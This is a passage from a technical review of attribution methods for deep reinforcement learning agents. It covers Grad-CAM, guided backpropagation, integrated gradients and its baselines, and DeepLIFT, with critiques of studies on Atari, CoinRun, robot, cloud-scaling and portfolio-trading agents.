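*Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM* (Joo and Kim, 2019) also studied actor-critic agents, on several Atari games, and its evidence was again visual. According to Hickling and colleagues, the highlights generally fell on the more important parts of the screen, and Joo and Kim thought the maps would be useful to experts rather than to the general public.

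Their follow-up, *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM* (Joo and Kim, 2020), reports that the convolutional layer mostly detected objects, which is a reason to doubt that such maps explain actions. Joo and Kim showed an agent trained on DemonAttack 1,000 screenshots from each of four other games and measured how closely its Grad-CAM maps matched the objects on the screen. The similarity score was 0.62 for Phoenix, 0.46 for Pong, 0.32 for Space Invaders and 0.17 for Seaquest. When they retrained only the dense layers for each new game, the games with higher scores benefited more from the transfer.

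The test is quantitative but small, with only four games and one source agent. It also affects how the earlier maps should be interpreted, a point Joo and Kim did not pursue. The DemonAttack agent had never played Phoenix, so its choice of action there could hardly rest on an understanding of the game, yet its heatmaps still picked out the objects. A map that covers the ball or the enemies may therefore show only that the filters respond to objects, whether or not those objects influenced the choice of action.

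### Guided backpropagation and debugging

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compares six saliency techniques on four agents playing Breakout and Seaquest: a dueling Q-network with four input frames, a recurrent version of it with an attention module, and two actor-critic agents, one of them recurrent. The recurrent Q-network was the strongest and scored 9,521 points in Seaquest.

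Besides plain gradients and Grad-CAM, they used guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at every ReLU. If $x$ is a unit's input in the forward pass and $g$ the signal that arrives from the layer above, the unit passes back

$$g' = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } x > 0 \text{ and } g > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU wherever the ReLU's input satisfies $x > 0$. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive. This discards signals that would lower the output and makes the picture cleaner, but the result is no longer the derivative of the output. Pixels can still receive negative scores because the first layer's filters contain negative weights and no ReLU lies between them and the input. Guided Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the coarse heatmap by the guided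 backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

Rosynski and colleagues added two variants of Grad-CAM. G1Grad-CAM uses the guided backpropagation rule in Grad-CAM's backward pass, and G2Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the guided backpropagation map.

Rosynski and colleagues found guided backpropagation the best overall, and Grad-CAM clearest at the first convolutional layer. At higher layers, Grad-CAM often highlighted the wrong places or inverted the map, leaving the background bright and the objects dark. The inversions degraded both versions that multiply two maps together, because a zero over an object in one map erases it from the product. G1Grad-CAM worked well mainly for the dueling network in Breakout, where it showed the ball and paddle along with their recent positions. Rosynski and colleagues interpreted these trails as a representation of time. The first layer's grid is fine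 enough to show where the ball has been, but the map doesn't show which frame each position came from.

Their criterion for a good result favours maps that show objects. They call a highlight stable if it is visible in most frames of a video, which is little evidence that it affects the action. When they looked for action-dependent highlights, such as a fish that stands out because the submarine is swimming away from it, they found none with Grad-CAM or G1Grad-CAM. They suspected that averaging had blurred the differences. Their use of the first layer may also have contributed, given what Selvaraju and colleagues found in shallow layers of classifiers. Guided backpropagation does not solve the problem, because Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps for different classes nearly identical.

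The Seaquest maps also weaken Weitkamp and colleagues' reading of the dark oxygen bar. Grad-CAM did not highlight the bar for any of Rosynski and colleagues' agents, including the strong recurrent one, which surfaced when its oxygen ran out. Guided backpropagation did highlight the bar for that agent, but also in the value stream of the dueling network, which never learned to surface. So neither a dark bar in a Grad-CAM map nor an agent's failure to surface shows that the network ignores oxygen.

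The stronger evidence in this study concerns programming errors, where the maps led to corrections that the team could check.

- An early version of the recurrent Q-network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, enough to look healthy. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. The team found two errors there: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two streams merged.
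- An actor-critic agent with bidirectional recurrent layers (which read a sequence both forwards and backwards) did not learn, and its map was blank. Maps of individual layers showed that learning stopped after the first three. The agent began to learn properly once the team replaced the bidirectional layers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent layer.
- In the dueling network, a heatmap exposed frames stacked in the wrong way.

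The team could have found the bidirectional fault without a Grad-CAM image. The gradients at the output were zero when the team printed them, and printing their size layer by layer would have found the same break. The value-stream errors are a better argument for using Grad-CAM, because they could not be seen from the score alone.

Rosynski and colleagues also claim that G1Grad-CAM can reveal whether a network is learning up to five times sooner than rewards can. After 325 episodes of Seaquest, when the agent had chosen three quarters of its moves at random, the map already highlighted the fish and the submarine. Rewards gave a clear signal only after 1,500 episodes. However, their experiments include no map from an untrained network. Random filters also respond to a bright fish on a plain background, so early highlights might appear without any learning. Their claim that guided backpropagation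 does more than detect edges in agents also lacks the randomisation check it would require.

Two of the Seaquest agents scored well by staying at one depth and shooting left and right. Guided backpropagation showed strong gradients on fish at that depth and hardly any on fish elsewhere. Rosynski and colleagues inferred from these maps that the agents would cope poorly if the fish arrived from other directions, but they did not test this by changing the game.

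### Uses since 2025

Game studies still use Grad-CAM to follow training. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five agents on ten levels of the platform game CoinRun and made Grad-CAM maps at five checkpoints. Three of the agents were curiosity-driven, meaning they received extra reward for reaching situations that a separate network predicted poorly. The maps covered 37.6% of the frame for one of these agents and 28.1% for a deep Q-network, with the other three agents in between. Pandev treats wide coverage as a strength, but, as with the SARFA maps, size does not measure accuracy. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no brightness threshold for counting a pixel as covered, and it describes the Q-network's maps as narrow in one passage and diffuse in another.

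One of Pandev's agents contains a transformer, a network that divides its input into pieces called tokens and uses attention to exchange information among them. Convolutional layers process the frame before the transformer does, so Grad-CAM can still be applied to their feature maps.

Grad-CAM can also reduce the number of game states a person must inspect. In 2021, Dao and colleagues grouped Atari states in which the agent's Grad-CAM maps were similar, according to Hickling and colleagues.

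Several recent robotics papers use Grad-CAM to compare visual encoders, the parts of the network that process camera images. *Video2Act* (2025) compares three encoders on tasks such as closing a laptop and reports that the highlights of its own encoder stayed on the relevant objects, while those of the other two drifted. *FEWT* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a two-armed robot but, unusually, warns that its maps do not prove that decisions are correct. Both comparisons rely on visual inspection of the maps.

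Robot policies with continuous actions have no class logit, and some papers use the training loss as the target instead. *PointMapPolicy* (2025), which trains a robot by imitation, uses the loss of its diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into a movement in small steps) with the variant Grad-CAM++. The target in *DynaFLIP* (2026) is the negative squared error between the predicted action and the correct one. This changes the question considerably. For a single action value $\hat u$ and a correct value $u$,

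$$\nabla\big[-(\hat u-u)^2\big] = -2(\hat u-u)\,\nabla \hat u .$$

If the prediction is exactly right, the gradient is zero and the map is blank. The gradient has opposite signs for predictions slightly above and below the correct value, so the ReLU keeps opposite evidence in the two cases. *DynaFLIP* interprets the bright regions as those that most support accurate prediction. By the formula, they are the regions where stronger activation would reduce the remaining error, which may differ from the regions that produced the action. The method also needs a known correct action, which an agent that learns from rewards does not have.

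Vision transformers raise a further difficulty because they have no convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a token, so the user has to choose a substitute for the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer to take the substitute from and two ways to compute the weights. For a standard model with 12 layers, this gives 144 possible heatmaps of one image for one class. In the paper's heatmaps of a terrier photograph, some covered the dog, others covered the background, and some looked almost inverted.

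Wall and colleagues then read 175 computer vision papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Only 26, about 15%, justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to these networks. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. *DynaFLIP* does state which layer it uses, the normalisation step before attention in the last block, so a reader could at least reproduce its maps.

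*LaST-R1* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a transformer robot policy before and after reinforcement learning, using the attention from its action tokens to its image tokens. For a version that outputs actions directly, the highlights were scattered before this training and clustered around the gripper after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the training method *LaST-R1* proposes, the highlights moved from the object to its destination as the task progressed. The paper presents this as confirmation that the robot's internal processing matches its physical execution. The maps are consistent with that reading, but a policy could also show the same shift if its attention followed whichever object was nearest the gripper.

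Some work uses no gradients. *Multi-View Unified Camera Fields* (2026) averages the attention from action tokens to image tokens over selected layers, all attention heads and all steps of the action generator. The paper specifies each of these choices and does not compare policies by the brightness of their maps. An attention weight gives the share of information that an action token draws from an image patch, but without a gradient it does not show whether that information changed the action.

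## Integrated gradients, the choice of baseline, and portfolio management

Grad-CAM needs convolutional feature maps, so it cannot explain an agent whose state is a list of share prices or server loads. Integrated gradients works with any differentiable network. It gives a signed score to every input feature, including every pixel of every frame in a stack, and the scores add up to a known total. But the user has to choose a baseline, which is harder for an agent than for an image classifier.

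### The path integral and its approximation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to correct a fault in plain gradients. A network's output often levels off once the evidence for it is strong enough, and the gradient there is zero even for the features that raised the output. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

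Integrated gradients collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. If $F$ is the target output, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The line starts at the baseline, where $\alpha = 0$, and reaches the input at $\alpha = 1$. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the full rise in the output.

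In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The exact scores satisfy completeness, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$. Summing the integrand over all features gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

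Completeness also lets users check the approximation. In the example above, the total should be 1, but 10 points give a score of 0.8 and 100 points give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to compare the sum with the correct total and add points if the gap is too large.

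Other methods also satisfy completeness but can divide the same total differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value at every point on the line. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. Sarpong and Commey caution that such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. None of these results determines which baseline to choose.

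### Two explanations of one move

Suppose an agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to meet a falling ball. Let $b$ be the ball's horizontal position and $p$ the paddle's, both measured from the left edge on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's preference for moving right is $2(b - p)$. With the ball at 0.8 and the paddle at 0.5, the preference is 0.6 and the agent moves right. The function is linear, so integrated gradients multiplies each feature's coefficient by its value minus its baseline value.

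| Baseline $(b', p')$ | Preference at baseline | Ball | Paddle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector (0, 0) | 0 | +1.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both in the middle (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| An earlier state (0.9, 0.2) | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The paddle has a large negative score for moving right under the zero baseline and a score of zero under the middle baseline. Both sets of scores sum to 0.6, and both are correct, but a person debugging the agent would draw different conclusions from them. The first set compares the state with one in which the ball and paddle are both at the left edge, and the second with one in which both are in the middle.

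Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero. Here, any baseline $(c, c)$ qualifies, because the preference is zero whenever the ball is directly above the paddle. The paddle's score is then $2c - 1$, which can still be anything from −1 to +1.

They also advise that the baseline should carry no signal. For an object classifier, a black image meets both conditions fairly well, since it contains no objects and the classifier gives it a score near zero. In an agent's state, zero often has a meaning of its own. A position of zero is the left edge of the screen, and a blood-glucose level of zero would be fatal. There is also no reason for a Q-value to be near zero when the input is blank.

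### Black frames, averages and earlier states

A black frame removes the ball, paddles and score together, so the attributions explain the difference between this position and an empty screen. That may be acceptable for a value estimate, but it is a strange comparison for a choice between "up" and "down". The factor $x_i - x'_i$ also gives any pixel that is already black a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. In one version of the platform game CoinRun, two small squares in the corner of the screen show the agent's velocity. A black square on the left means that the agent is moving left at full speed, but integrated gradients with a black baseline would always give that square a score of zero.

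When the state is a list of numbers, the usual baseline is the zero vector, the counterpart of the black frame. Its meaning depends on how the programmer scaled each feature. If every feature has had its average subtracted, zero is the average state. If the features are unscaled, zero can be neutral for one and extreme for another. For example, traders compute both MACD and the relative strength index from past prices. Zero is neutral for MACD, which is the difference between a short and a long moving average. The relative strength index runs from 0 to 100, and zero means that the price never rose during the period.

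Using the average of the states the agent visits as the baseline avoids extreme values. An agent that tracks the ball well keeps the paddle near it, so in the example the average would be close to (0.5, 0.5). But with images, the average frame blurs many balls and paddles into a picture the game never displays. A safer method is to draw many real states, compute the attributions against each of them and average the scores. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the completeness property for this method, in which the averaged scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the mean output over all the baselines. The two methods agree for the linear paddle example, but generally not for a deep network. Since the visited states change with the policy, comparisons between two stages of training should use the same baseline states for both.

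Using an earlier state from the same game as the baseline shows what changed the agent's preference, a question that has no counterpart in image classification. In the last row of the table, the baseline is the state a moment ago, when the ball was at 0.9 and the paddle at 0.2. The preference for "right" has since fallen from 1.4 to 0.6, mostly because the paddle has moved closer to the ball. Both scores are negative even though the agent still moves right, so a viewer who read them as reasons for the move would get them backwards. For a frame stack, one could also fill all four baseline slots with the oldest frame. The scores would then show how the motion since that frame affects the output.

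### Inputs along the path

Even when the baseline and the input are both real states, most points between them may not be. Halfway from a black frame to a Pong frame, the ball has half its normal brightness. Halfway between two real frames, there are two half-bright balls. An agent that trained only on normal frames has never met either picture, and its network may respond to them in arbitrary ways. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at these points all the same. (The path is purely a line between two inputs. Methods that integrate expected reward along the states an agent passes through in time use a different kind of path.)

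Checking completeness cannot reveal this problem. If the network behaves oddly in the middle of the path, that might add 0.5 to the ball's score and subtract 0.5 from the paddle's, leaving the sum correct. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about Shapley values, which mix features from the input and the baseline and may therefore produce combinations unlike anything in the training data. The concern also applies to the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses, at least for images.

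In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) show that the output of image classifiers on 100 photographs was nearly flat at the start of the path, then changed rapidly before levelling off. The gradients in the two flat parts were mostly noise. Several variants of the method try to avoid this by blurring the image progressively, steering the path through regions with small gradients, or averaging over baselines from the data. The black image is still the standard baseline, and Myana and colleagues use it for all the path methods they compare.

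Their own variant splits each small change in output among the features by a softmax over the squared gradients. On average, it was about 47 times more stable than the next-best method under small input changes, but only 0.44% better on tests of faithfulness. They tested it on classifiers, and it would suit agents less well. In the paddle example, the gradients are 2 and −2, so their squares are equal and each feature receives +0.3. The paddle's position would then count as a reason to move right, even with the baseline (0.5, 0.5), where the paddle is in the same position as in the input.

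### A CoinRun agent and its hidden layer

The baseline can also be a set of activations inside the network instead of an image. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used such a baseline in *Understanding RL Vision* to study an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. They trained the agent for about 2 billion steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent sees one 64 × 64 frame at a time and has no memory. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it takes.

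Their target output was this value estimate. They split the network at its third convolutional layer, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for frame $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. The attributions go to the activations instead of the pixels:

$$\Big(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha\Big)\odot A(x).$$

The baseline is a layer in which every activation is zero, meaning that no filter has detected anything. This is closer to an absence of signal than a black frame is. The network's value estimate at this baseline was of the same order as its average estimate, so a positive score roughly means better prospects than usual. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with 10 points, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The path may still pass through activation patterns that no real frame would cause, because it scales all the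 activations down together.

The layer has 32 channels, which is too many to inspect one by one. The team collected attributions from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of positive numbers as combinations of a few patterns. Because the team ran it on attributions instead of activations, it selected the patterns that mattered for the value estimate. In one example, the four patterns responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Coins usually raised the value estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

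The team used these maps to investigate mistakes. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play.

### What happened when the team removed a feature

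Hilton and colleagues then checked the features by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction of a feature in the space of 32 channels, multiplying the next layer's weights by $P = I - vv^{\top}/\lVert v\rVert^2$ removes that direction and leaves the others intact. If the agent relies on the buzzsaw feature, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded why it failed.

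| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is much stronger evidence than a sensible-looking heatmap, because the attributions led to a specific prediction that could have failed, about how the agent would behave. The second edit was a little less precise than the team claims. They report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but failures due to enemies moving right rose about eightfold. They point out that enemies can change direction.

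When the team made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about two fifths of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the maps missed. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered. The test also shows only whether a feature matters to the agent, which depends little on the baseline, and not whether the size or sign of a score in any given frame is right.

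Hilton and colleagues report some scores with strange signs. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score in one position and a negative score right next to it. Their best explanation is that the network learned from features that usually appear together. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Its estimates would be the same either way, and the attributions would correctly reflect whichever version it had learned.

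Because of the same overlap, a positive score for the coin does not by itself show that the agent is aiming for the coin. In later experiments on a nearly identical version of the game, trained agents headed for the end of the level rather than the coin. The coin would also have a positive score for such an agent if it reliably marked the end of the level.

The maps also became much harder to read when the agent trained on fewer levels. Two researchers rated the features of agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable at 100 levels and 84% at 100,000. The agents trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized them, and they completed fewer than two thirds of new ones. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess how many levels each agent had trained on.

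### Server loads in place of pixels

Attribution scores are easier to check against common sense when the state is a few named measurements. In *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023) trained agents to rent virtual machines in a simulated data centre. The state has seven metrics, including processor use, memory use, the share of machines already rented and how long jobs wait. The agent can add or remove a small, medium or large machine, or do nothing. Its reward is the negative sum of the rental cost, at $0.20 per machine per hour, and a small penalty for each second of delay.

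Małota and colleagues attributed the Q-value or policy output of the chosen action. In one case, a deep Q-network removed a large machine although processors were busy, jobs were waiting and few machines were running. The two metrics of processor use had the highest attribution scores. They concluded that the decision was wrong and that processor use had caused it. The bar chart helps an operator see where to start looking. But busy processors may have raised the Q-values of all seven actions alike, as the remaining lives did in the Breakout example.

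In Małota and colleagues' second case, a PPO agent removed a large machine when most machines were already rented and every other metric was close to zero. The share of rented machines received nearly all the credit. The paper does not state the baseline. If it was the zero vector, the other metrics would score near zero unless the gradients were very steep, because each score is a multiple of $x_i - x'_i$. An empty queue is a good reason to remove a machine, but integrated gradients could credit it only with a nonzero baseline for the queue, such as its typical length.

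The PPO agent's input covered 15 time steps, and the method gave each metric a separate score at each step. For a deep Q-network with the same kind of input, Małota and colleagues tracked the average absolute scores during training. The scores were spread over many metrics and steps at first, but by the end they were concentrated on three metrics and the three latest steps. The comparison with an untrained network makes this change better evidence of learning than the early Grad-CAM maps of Rosynski and colleagues. Małota and colleagues suggest that one could drop the older steps from the input, though they did not try it.

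They dropped one low-scoring metric, the recent waiting time, and retrained a recurrent PPO agent without it. The new agent performed about as well, and the scores of the other metrics barely changed. This supports using the scores to select features, but it is weaker evidence that the first agent had ignored the metric, because the state also includes the total waiting time, which the new agent could have used instead.

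### Guan and Liu's trading agents

In portfolio management, an agent divides an investor's money among several assets and revises the division at regular intervals. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Guan and Liu, 2021) applied integrated gradients to agents that trade the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index once a day. The state includes four technical indicators for each stock: MACD, the relative strength index, the commodity channel index and the average directional index. The action is a portfolio weight for each stock, and the reward is the portfolio's return.

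They applied integrated gradients to the expected reward under the agent's policy $\pi$, as a function of the indicators, not to the weight that the network gives to a stock. They describe the resulting feature weights as coefficients in a linear regression between reward and features. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so integrating along a path adds little to the gradient at a single point. Each indicator's weight at time $t$, written $M^\pi(t)_k$, mainly reflects how strongly the portfolio's return is associated with that indicator.

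The reference for comparison is a linear model fitted in hindsight. It finds the best portfolio weights for each day on the assumption that the day's stock returns are already known, and its coefficients $\beta(t)$ show which indicators would have been useful. Single-step prediction power is the correlation between the agent's feature weights and $\beta(t)$, averaged over the trading days. For multi-step prediction power, Guan and Liu replaced $\beta(t)$ with its average over the next $W = 20$ days, counting from day $t$:

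$$\beta^W(t) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}\beta(t+j).$$

They expected the reinforcement learning agents to do better on the multi-step measure because these agents maximize long-term reward. They expected ordinary prediction models to do better on the single-step measure. The agents used PPO and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm. The prediction models were a support vector machine, a linear regression, a decision tree and a random forest. All of them trained on data from January 2009 to June 2020 and traded from July 2020 to September 2021.

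| Model | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Single-step correlation | Multi-step correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.0% | 2.11 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| A2C | 34% | 2.04 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| Support vector machine | 26.2% | 1.53 | 0.034 | −0.006 |
| Linear regression | 17.6% | 0.59 | 0.055 | −0.03 |
| Decision tree | 10.8% | 0.45 | 0.068 | −0.03 |
| Random forest | 6.5% | 0.36 | 0.052 | −0.015 |
| Dow Jones index | 31.2% | 2.0 | – | – |

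The pattern matches Guan and Liu's prediction about the two kinds of model, and they conclude that a higher multi-step correlation indicates a higher Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility. They had also expected single-step correlation to rise with performance, but the result was nearly the opposite. PPO had the lowest single-step correlation and the best Sharpe ratio, while the decision tree had the highest correlation and one of the worst ratios.

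All these correlations are tiny. Each day's correlation is calculated from only four pairs of numbers, one per indicator, and with so few pairs, unrelated numbers have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about half the time. Averaging over 295 trading days reduces this noise, and in Guan and Liu's test, PPO's multi-step mean of 0.09 differs from zero at the 5% level, while A2C's does so only at the 10% level. But 20-day windows that start one day apart share 19 days, and only 14 non-overlapping windows fit in the trading period, so the test probably understates the uncertainty. The tests also compare each mean only with zero, so they don't show that the agents' correlations are higher than the other models'.

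### Does agreement with hindsight show a correct explanation?

Guan and Liu treat the correlation as a measure of how well a model predicts the market. The correlation does not support the explanation, because the reference model describes what would have been profitable and contains no information about the agent.

A faithful explanation of an agent that trades badly has to differ from the reference. Suppose an agent bases its trades entirely on MACD during a period when only the relative strength index predicted returns. A correct explanation would put all the weight on MACD, and its correlation with the reference would be −0.33. A false explanation that put all the weight on the relative strength index would have a correlation of 1.

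Using return as the target also makes the attributions include associations that come from the market rather than the policy. An agent that always held the 30 stocks in equal shares would ignore every indicator, yet its return from each stock would still be associated with MACD whenever stocks with a high MACD rose more than the rest. To find out what the policy responds to, one would have to attribute a stock's portfolio weight to the indicators, then change an indicator and check whether the agent's allocation shifts as the attribution score predicts.

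### SHAP and LIME on a technology portfolio

In *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, De-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025) do explain the allocation itself. They object that Guan and Liu's approach fails if the linear approximation is poor. They also claim that all four earlier methods, including Guan and Liu's, explain a model's decisions only during training, not while it trades. That is wrong about Guan and Liu's method, because its correlations cover the 295 days of the trading period.

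The 2024 preprint of the same paper describes the experiments in detail. They use a PPO agent that trades shares in Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. The state's 20 features are the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of each share. The agent has six outputs, one for each share and one for cash. It trained on prices from 2015 to 2017 and traded from 2017 to 2018. The team saved the agent's states and actions during training and used them to build the explanations.

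The first of three methods ranked features by overall importance and put Apple's closing price first. SHAP measured how far each price moved the output for Apple from the model's average output over the whole dataset. Using this average as the baseline avoids a zero baseline, at which every share would be worthless. LIME explained single decisions. On one day the agent gave Apple 21% of the portfolio, and the main contributions came from Visa's highest price and Alibaba's closing price on the previous day. For Adobe, which received 16%, Visa and Alibaba prices counted in favour and Apple prices against.

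The team sees such links between companies as a sign that the model understands broader market trends. In their hypothetical example, an investor finds that Alibaba's opening price raised Apple's weight and remembers good news about Alibaba that had lifted the whole technology sector. A simpler explanation, which requires no understanding of the market, is that portfolio weights sum to 1, so any price that lowers one asset's weight must raise the weight of at least one other.

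The features also overlap, because a share's four prices on the same day are usually within a few percent of one another, so the network could rely on any of them with almost the same result. That may be why the most important of the four varied from company to company. The team took this variation as a reason to keep them all. LIME has particular trouble with such inputs, because altering the prices separately can create a day when a share's lowest price is above its highest.

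The team did not alter high-scoring prices to see whether the agent reallocated its money, and they left tests with real investors for future work. They conclude that the three methods confirm their hypothesis that such an agent's predictions can be explained, but the experiments support a much weaker claim, that the methods return plausible numbers for a trading agent.

Another option is to build the explanation into the network. González Cortés, Onieva and colleagues (2024), in *Portfolio construction using explainable reinforcement learning*, added attention layers to an agent that trades shares from the French CAC-40 index, and read the importance of each variable from those layers. The agent beat an equally weighted portfolio on data it had not trained on. This approach needs no baseline, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network with attention, an input can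 also influence the output through the network's memory, which the attention weights don't capture.

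## DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation in policy networks

Integrated gradients evaluates the network at many points between the baseline and the input, and for game frames most of those points are images the agent has never seen. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the baseline and the input, records how much each unit's activation differs between the two, and assigns the difference in output to the input features in one backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and simulated DNA. Researchers have since used DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, an older related method, to study agents, follow how they learn and help train them.

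### Multipliers and the chain rule

Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between a unit's activation on the input and its activation on the baseline, and $\Delta t$ the difference in the target output. DeepLIFT gives each unit $x_i$ in a layer a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ and requires these contributions to add up to $\Delta t$, which is completeness. Dividing a contribution by the unit's own difference gives a multiplier:

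$$m(x \to t) = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole step from baseline to input. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If the features $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which in turn feed $z$, then

$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\; m(y_j \to z).$$

A program therefore needs rules only for single layers. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight, and the bias cancels because it is the same in both runs. For a function of one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$. If $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the program uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

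The function $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the previous section shows the effect. Its gradient is zero at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT computes the attribution in three steps.

| Quantity | At the baseline | At the input | Difference | Multiplier for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| $z = 1 - x$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
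| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, so $x$ contributes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the full change in output. Integrated gradients gave the same answer but needed 100 points to get within 2% of it.

Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where both inputs equal 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a method that erases one feature at a time scores both as irrelevant. DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5. The same problem can arise when either of two cues is enough for an agent's decision, such as a coin and a wall that both mark the end of a level.

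Gradients also change abruptly when a unit switches on, which matters for agents because people often watch their heatmaps as video. For example, suppose a ReLU unit outputs zero until $x$ passes 10 and $x - 10$ after that. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x$ a score of 0 at 9.9 and 10.1 at 10.1, even though the unit's output has risen only to 0.1. An object could therefore light up suddenly in the heatmap between two nearly identical frames. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero gives scores of 0 and 0.1 for the same two inputs.

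DeepLIFT depends on the baseline as much as integrated gradients does. For the linear paddle example, the two methods give identical scores under every baseline. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) suggests using a baseline image with a specific property that the user wants to measure differences from. For a Pong agent, that could be the same frame with the ball on the other side of the paddle, which would be a real game position and would limit the explanation to the ball.

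Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend explaining logits instead of softmax probabilities, then subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. For Q-values, the same correction explains an action's margin over the mean Q-value, which is the target recommended in the section on target outputs. In that section's Breakout example, it would reduce the attribution score for the remaining lives from 8 to 0.

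### The RevealCancel rule

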